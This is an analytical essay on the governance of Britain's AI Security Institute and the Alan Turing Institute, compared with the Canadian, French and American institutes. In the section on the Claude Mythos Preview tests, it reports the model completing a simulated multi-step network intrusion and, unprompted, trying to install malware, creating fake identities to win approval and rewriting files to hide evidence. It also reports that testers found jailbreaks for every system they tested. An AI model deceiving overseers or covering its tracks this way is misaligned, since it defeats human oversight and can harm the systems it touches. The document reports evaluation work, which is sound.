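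Canada's government gave Mila only part of the work on AI safety. This suggests that a government may want its own AI safety office even when it has a national institute with a strong record, so Britain's decision to keep a unit in DSIT does not in itself show a low opinion of the Turing. But Canada gave its established institutes a part in the research and a say in its direction, whereas DSIT gave the Turing neither money nor a seat on the advisory board when it set up AISI.

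The Canadian programme took its first priorities from the international report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio led and AISI staffed with British government funding.

France created INESIA without making it a separate legal entity, according to Campus France. Its members are the cyber-security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. InDiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads the network with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

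This arrangement suggests one way to handle the need for secrecy. Officials with access to classified information run it and can bring in ANSSI, while the scientists stay with their usual employers. The Turing could have joined a similar British network alongside GCHQ and Porton Down.

France had more testing experience to draw on, though. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in fields from language processing to robotics. It had also agreed on a joint evaluation programme with Inria eight months before INESIA opened, according to LNE's *AI* (2024). The evaluation count is LNE's own, and most of those systems must have been far simpler than a frontier model, but the Turing had no comparable history of routine testing in 2023. INESIA has no published budget or staff figure, so it is hard to tell how much the network does beyond what its members were already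 doing.

### The American institute under two presidents

At the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced a US institute, which it put in NIST, whose scientists develop measurements and technical standards. Like the Turing, NIST existed long before anyone worried about frontier models. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary can change what it does without needing trustees to agree.

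The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published joint tests with AISI later that year. In June 2025, under President Donald Trump, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its other tasks were to study rival countries' systems, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help the United States dominate international standards.

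Testing continued after the change of government. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities. Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do.

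CAISI's mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations of these dangers, although its agreements also allowed classified tests with experts from other agencies. American officials therefore thought that scientists could do useful work on weapons and cyber-attacks without handling secrets. This weakens DSIT's claim that only governments could run tests related to national security, but CAISI was itself part of a government and could call on those experts.

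Politics did more damage to the centre's leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

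By October it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The White House also wanted closer control. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress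 findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

Prime Minister Sunak had given the British Taskforce direct access to him for much the same reasons, and most accounts treat this as a strength. But his government announced the arrangement at the start, while the American one was informal and the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

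In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. It has still published some material, including guidance, listed by NIST under the centre's new name, on responding to incidents during training and testing. Several of its recent public assessments are of Chinese models: DeepSeek's, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the AI Security Institute, Kimi K3. A centre told to promote American AI would find it easier to publish unfavourable findings about these models than about OpenAI's. There is no known evidence that it has suppressed a result, but it has published so little about unreleased American models that outsiders could not easily tell.

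A bill introduced by Representative Josh Gottheimer in November 2026 would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, he argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument supports DSIT's case against relying on a charity, but it also counts against leaving the most sensitive tests to a science agency such as NIST.

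A British minister could not have moved the Alan Turing Institute's staff into Downing Street or dismissed its chief executive, but the government could have put pressure on it in other ways because it depended on state money.

### Access and money

Of the six institutes, only the British and American ones are known to have tested unreleased models. Microsoft announced testing agreements with both in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

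Being part of a government was not enough to get an institute access to companies' models. Anthropic let AISI assess Claude Mythos but left out Canada's institute, which has its office in a government department, and France's, which answers to the prime minister's defence secretariat.

Money does not fully explain the pattern either. Canada spends C$10 million a year on its institute, less than a tenth of the £65 million that British ministers planned for AISI. But the American centre has about an eighth of AISI's budget, and companies still share their models with it. Most of the leading developers are American and have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their own government. Britain had less power over them, but Sunak had secured promises from them in 2023, and AISI was testing models at least three months before Singapore designated its institute.

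Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). As the minister responsible for AISI, she had good reason to say so. Countries can also adopt AISI's tests without placing their own institutes inside a government department.

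The foreign cases show that a government could give an existing research body the job of running an AI safety institute, and Korea did so in about six months. They are much weaker evidence about whether the Turing would have matched AISI, because none of the five countries has both given a research body AISI's budget and had its head of government ask AI companies to co-operate with it.

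## 2024 to 2026: how the two British institutions developed

By late 2026 AISI was one of the few bodies in the world that regularly tested frontier models before release. The Turing had lost its chief executive, closed or finished dozens of projects and turned towards defence. This contrast makes the 2023 decision to build AISI outside the Turing look wise, but ministers could not have foreseen it. They also helped to produce it by planning to spend more on AISI each year than the Turing's entire income.

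### AISI's growth and main findings

AISI had about 14 researchers when ministers made it permanent, and its total staff later grew to about 250. It is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings. Models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software engineering tasks rose from below 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. In biology and chemistry, models beat researchers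 with PhDs on knowledge tests and helped non-experts do laboratory work they could not previously do.

AISI also estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a one-hour limit would become eight hours in two years. By May 2026 the government was citing newer AISI research, in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, as evidence that these abilities were advancing faster than ever.

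To measure such changes, a team has to stay together and keep getting new models. The Turing funded three-year posts at Oxford in 2023, so a university project could have kept a team together, but it would have struggled to get new models because academics mostly worked with models that were already public.

The findings on safeguards were mixed. AISI's testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, equivalent to an increase from ten minutes to nearly seven hours. Yet they found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. DSIT, which also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, emphasised the improvement and said the companies were making "huge strides", but it admitted in the same sentence that every system was still vulnerable.

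AISI's scope had narrowed by then. When Kyle changed its name in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious risks to security, including crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech. In 2023, DSIT had named the Turing for only one area of AISI's work, AI's effects on society. The new scope therefore left the Turing with less to contribute, at least until the Turing itself moved towards security.

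In keeping with this change, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. The appointment would probably strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont replaced Ollie Ilott, whom DSIT had promoted to interim director general for AI. In August the prime minister had made Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI.

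These appointments gave people from AISI more influence over policy than the Turing's fellows usually had. They also left AISI with less time from people it needed, since Leung no longer worked only there.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In such attacks, an intruder usually has to get into one machine, collect passwords and use them to reach others, and a failure at any point can end the attempt. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

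Such a long test is demanding because a model must be reliable at every step. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would have to succeed at about 96 per cent of steps to finish three attempts in ten. A model that succeeded at 90 per cent of steps would finish only about three attempts in a hundred. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often try again. Still, a small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does, and testers who asked only short questions about hacking could miss the change.

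Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Under standard statistical assumptions, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. A simulation also can't fully show how the model would perform against a company whose staff noticed the intrusion and fought back. But an attacker can run a model repeatedly. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, so the seven failures were not very reassuring.

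Other governments took an interest in the result, and Britain promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of AI security institutes that July, according to Reuters.

AISI later saw more worrying behaviour from Mythos. In a test described in Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the model tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

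Neither test obviously depended on state secrets. The testers needed good engineers, a realistic simulation and access to the model. A well-funded team at the Turing could have had the first two. Coleman and Lawrence credit AISI's technical expertise for its early access to Mythos, and a charity could also have built up that expertise.

### Losing and regaining access to American models

AISI's access became less secure in June 2026, when President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coleman and Lawrence, the controls cut off AISI and restricted British access for three weeks, and Anthropic withdrew the models from American users as well.

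In September Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, a newer version, and that no organisation outside the United States had it. He said AISI still tested some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Later that month, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said that the White House wanted to secure the country's own systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI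 models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model.

A year earlier, the British and American governments had promised to deepen the partnership between their institutes and exchange staff. That agreement evidently did not give AISI a right to see American models at the same time as its American counterpart.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had both resumed sharing their newest models. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

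The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan said the government had spent weeks talking to American officials and the companies, at the United Nations and at a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. If this account is right, it is good evidence for keeping the testers close to ministers, because the obstacle was another government's policy, and the Turing's trustees could hardly have negotiated a change.

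But ministers could have negotiated for a team at the Turing too, as Sunak had for the Taskforce when it was only weeks old. Being part of the British state may even have been a disadvantage. Mint suggested that the White House might be worried about foreign governments getting powerful models before its own officials had assessed them. A foreign charity would probably have done no better, though, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States.

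### The move to the prime minister's office

Andy Burnham, prime minister by July 2026, disbanded DSIT. On 24 July the UK government announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The announcement was mostly about a new AI Taskforce in the same office. Ministers mentioned AISI in one sentence and did not explain the move.

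AISI had to move because its department was closing. Ministers could have made it an independent public body or placed it with the Turing, options they had also had in November 2023. They kept it inside the government and moved it closer to the prime minister, so whatever their reasons in 2023, they had not come to regret having the testers in government.

The move could increase AISI's influence. Ilott, AISI's founding director, now runs the new Taskforce. The Taskforce answers to Narayan, who attends Cabinet, and to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. If AISI finds a serious danger, its staff know the people who can act on it. Such contacts would have been useful that autumn, when Burnham was using AISI to argue that Britain should have a leading role in AI safety.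 However, the government did not say who AISI's own director would report to.

AISI's independence is more doubtful after the move because the new Taskforce also leads on getting public services to adopt AI. Suppose AISI found that a model could be tricked into revealing patients' records just as the Taskforce was persuading hospitals to use it. The testers would work in the same office as the people whose plans the finding would disrupt, and AISI's former director would be in charge of those plans. He might take the warning more seriously than most officials would, but he would also have a reason to want it kept quiet.

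DSIT already had this conflict when it ran AISI, because it also promoted the AI industry. The government has returned to something like its arrangement of April 2023, with AI safety and AI for public services together, though now in separate teams. This might make adoption safer if hospitals and schools heard about problems before they bought a product. For outsiders to trust the arrangement, AISI would need some protection, such as a right to publish its results without a minister's approval. The government did not mention any such protection in its announcement.

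Coleman and Lawrence want to go further and use Britain's expertise in AI safety as leverage to secure long-term access to advanced models. They suggest, for example, that AISI could develop ways to check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement to slow AI development. Technology that both countries needed would strengthen Britain's position. But if AISI became part of the bargaining over access, ministers would have another reason not to embarrass the companies whose models Britain wanted.

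Ministers are not known to have suppressed any finding since the move. Reports of Mythos's deceptive behaviour were circulating in August, so AISI's more alarming results were still reaching the public, but that was only a few weeks after the announcement.

AISI also gained no power over companies. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider a system for reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

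### The review of the Turing published in 2024

The panel that reviewed the Turing for EPSRC made some criticisms, including of its governance, that bear on whether the institute could have hosted a testing team, although the panel was not asking that question.

The panel struggled to work out how the Turing had spent its core grant and received no financial projections for the next five years. The Taskforce's £50 million a year would have been more than three times that grant. A funder would have wanted better accounts before giving the Turing that much, although it could have kept the money for testing in a separate budget.

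The institute also had no single process for checking the quality of its advice and technology. This would have been a serious weakness in a testing body, because ministers could wrongly conclude from a careless test that a dangerous model was safe. But AISI had to create its own procedures from scratch in 2023, and a new team at the Turing could have done the same.

The panel was most doubtful about the institute's work for government. Some departments found it too slow, even though the Turing had placed staff inside departments. The panel concluded that a body whose main job was to advise government would need a different way of working, "one which can respond at pace", as well as a mandate from higher up and much more money. Ministers had given the Taskforce all three in 2023, so to an extent the panel was criticising the Turing for lacking things that only the government could provide.

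Some of the evidence favoured the Turing. The panel praised its research engineers and singled out Project Bluebird, in which the institute and the air traffic company NATS had built an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. Directing aircraft is very different from testing an LLM, but a mistake could be just as serious, and the Turing had evidently managed a difficult technical project with a safety-conscious partner.

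The panel strongly criticised the Turing's original design, telling UKRI not to use that model again, for this institute or any other, without understanding the consequences. But EPSRC evidently thought the institute could be repaired, because after the review it provided £100 million over five years. This was £20 million a year, a third more than the old core grant.

### Ministers turn the Turing towards defence

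In July 2025 Kyle demanded that the Turing focus on defence. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not. On 15 August the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr, agreed to "step up" the institute's work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They also said they would continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's aims and the interests of private funders.

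Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, after months of unrest over job cuts and cancelled projects. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, accepted that the Turing should do some defence work but thought ministers were using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He wanted the institute to give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. But managers had allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). DSIT had mentioned the Turing in 2023 in connection with a part of AI safety close to those subjects.

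DSIT maintained that the Turing was independent, but also said that an institute so reliant on public money should expect the government to have "some kind of input on its future". This is a reason to doubt that AISI would have been free from political pressure at the Turing.

In October the institute announced a new programme that kept three subjects: defence and national security, the environment, and health. Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, reports that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit. Its new missions included protecting energy, transport and other essential services from cyber-attacks, and building digital models of patients' hearts. The institute also wanted to do more research on AI security, but testing companies' frontier models was not among the missions.

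By then Innes, three directors and the chief technology officer had left. Whistleblowers had accused the leadership of mismanaging money and allowing a toxic culture, and the Charity Commission was looking into the institute. Gurr said an independent third party had investigated the allegations and found "no substance" in them.

Despite these changes, the institute's funder, UKRI, judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" in a 2026 midterm review. The review panel wanted the institute to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also asked the institute to bring back external scientific advice, which it had apparently given up. The incoming chief executive had to prepare a plan by September 2026, which would then be assessed independently.

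George Williamson, the new chief executive, argued in October that Britain should not rely on foreign AI that it could not check and might lose access to, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He did not expect Britain to match the largest companies' spending, but thought it could develop smaller models of its own. On 23 October the institute advertised a permanent post for a scientist to work on British language models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* listed a salary of £96,000 to £115,000, within the range that AISI had offered its specialists in early 2024.

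In a sense, the Turing had resumed the work on a national LLM that it seemed to hand over to the Taskforce in 2023. The advertised salary also confirms that a charity can pay enough to compete for senior specialists, though one advertisement is not evidence that good candidates applied.

By the end of November, an academic review had found that the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money and was on the right course, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This may have been the independent assessment that UKRI had promised.

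### Work between AISI and the Turing

EPSRC's panel wanted a statement on how the Turing and AISI should divide their work, but there is no known version of one. UKRI did not mention AISI when it published its recommendations in 2026, nor does Horton when describing the Turing's new programme.

People from the Turing and AISI have contributed to the same work. For example, a Turing researcher took part in the international report on AI safety that AISI staffed. Yarin Gal held posts connected with both institutes. There is no known account of a joint project at the Laboratory for AI Security Research, another government-backed effort, although it would be an obvious place for the institutes to work together.

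AISI and the Turing now have more reason to co-operate than they did in 2023, and a greater risk of duplicating each other's work. AISI tests whether models can carry out cyber-attacks, while the Turing wants to protect power stations and railways from them. AISI could tell the Turing which kinds of attack the models had become good at, and the Turing could tell AISI which weaknesses mattered most in practice. Both would need to handle sensitive information. If they could do that together in 2026, the case for having kept all the researchers inside government in 2023 would look weaker.

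### Hindsight and the choice of 2023

Some of the Turing's problems were already there when ministers announced the Taskforce. Others came later.

| Problem at the Turing | When it became public | Whether it existed in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees' vetoes and slow decisions | 2024 | Yes, under the founding agreement |
| Slow replies to some departments | 2024 | Probably, since the panel heard about it later that year |
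| Unclear use of the core grant | 2024 | Probably, since the panel was looking back over five years |
| Staff unrest and departures of senior managers | 2025 | No known sign of it on this scale |
| Unsatisfactory strategic alignment and value for money | 2026 | Unclear, since the reviewers judged a changed institute against new priorities |

Officials who worked with the Turing could have known about the vetoes and slow replies before anyone reported them publicly, and those problems would have been fair reasons for caution. The resignations and complaints of 2025 are irrelevant to what ministers knew, although they might suggest the institute had weaknesses nobody had yet noticed.

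The 2023 decision may also have made the Turing's later troubles worse. Frontier AI safety became one of the government's main interests in AI, and AISI had the money, the contacts and the public attention. A large testing programme would have given the Turing the clear national purpose that reviewers kept saying it lacked, and might have made it easier to recruit.

However, there is little evidence for this. No critic in 2025 is known to have blamed the unrest on the loss of safety work, and EPSRC increased the institute's core funding after AISI was set up. The more immediate causes were job cuts, cancelled projects and Kyle's demand. A testing team at the Turing would have suffered from some of this turmoil unless ministers had protected its budget and management from the start.

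AISI's record is also hard to interpret, because the government put the unit in a department and at the same time gave it a large budget, a prime minister's support, promises of access from the companies and a single task. Even after the 2024 award, the £65 million a year that ministers had planned for AISI was more than three times the Turing's core grant of £20 million. Nobody has given a British research charity the same advantages, so AISI's success doesn't show how much being in a department helped.

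The Turing's defence programme did well under the same trustees as the rest of the institute, and EPSRC's panel praised its centre for security research. Ministers and UKRI then chose to rebuild the whole institute around defence and security. They evidently thought a charity could do security work in general, even after the Turing's troubles, but they may still have thought it unsuitable for testing companies' unreleased models.

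Ministers could redirect AISI more easily than the Turing. Kyle changed AISI's name and narrowed its scope with one announcement in February 2025. He demanded a change at the Turing that July, and more than a year later the institute was still working out its new mission with UKRI. A minister facing a technology that changes every few months would prefer AISI's arrangement. But the delay gave the Turing's trustees time to keep some health and environmental research that ministers had not prioritised. In a testing body, similar resistance could delay urgent tests, but it could just as easily protect unwelcome findings.

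The Turing has been more stable than AISI in some respects. AISI has had at least three directors since 2023 and the Turing at least three chief executives, but the Turing kept its name and legal form through every reorganisation of the government, while the department that housed AISI lasted less than four years. The move to the OPMC was presumably less disruptive for AISI's staff than the 2025 cuts were for the Turing's. But AISI's staff still depend on a prime minister's interest in their work, and Burnham's successors could move them again without asking Parliament.
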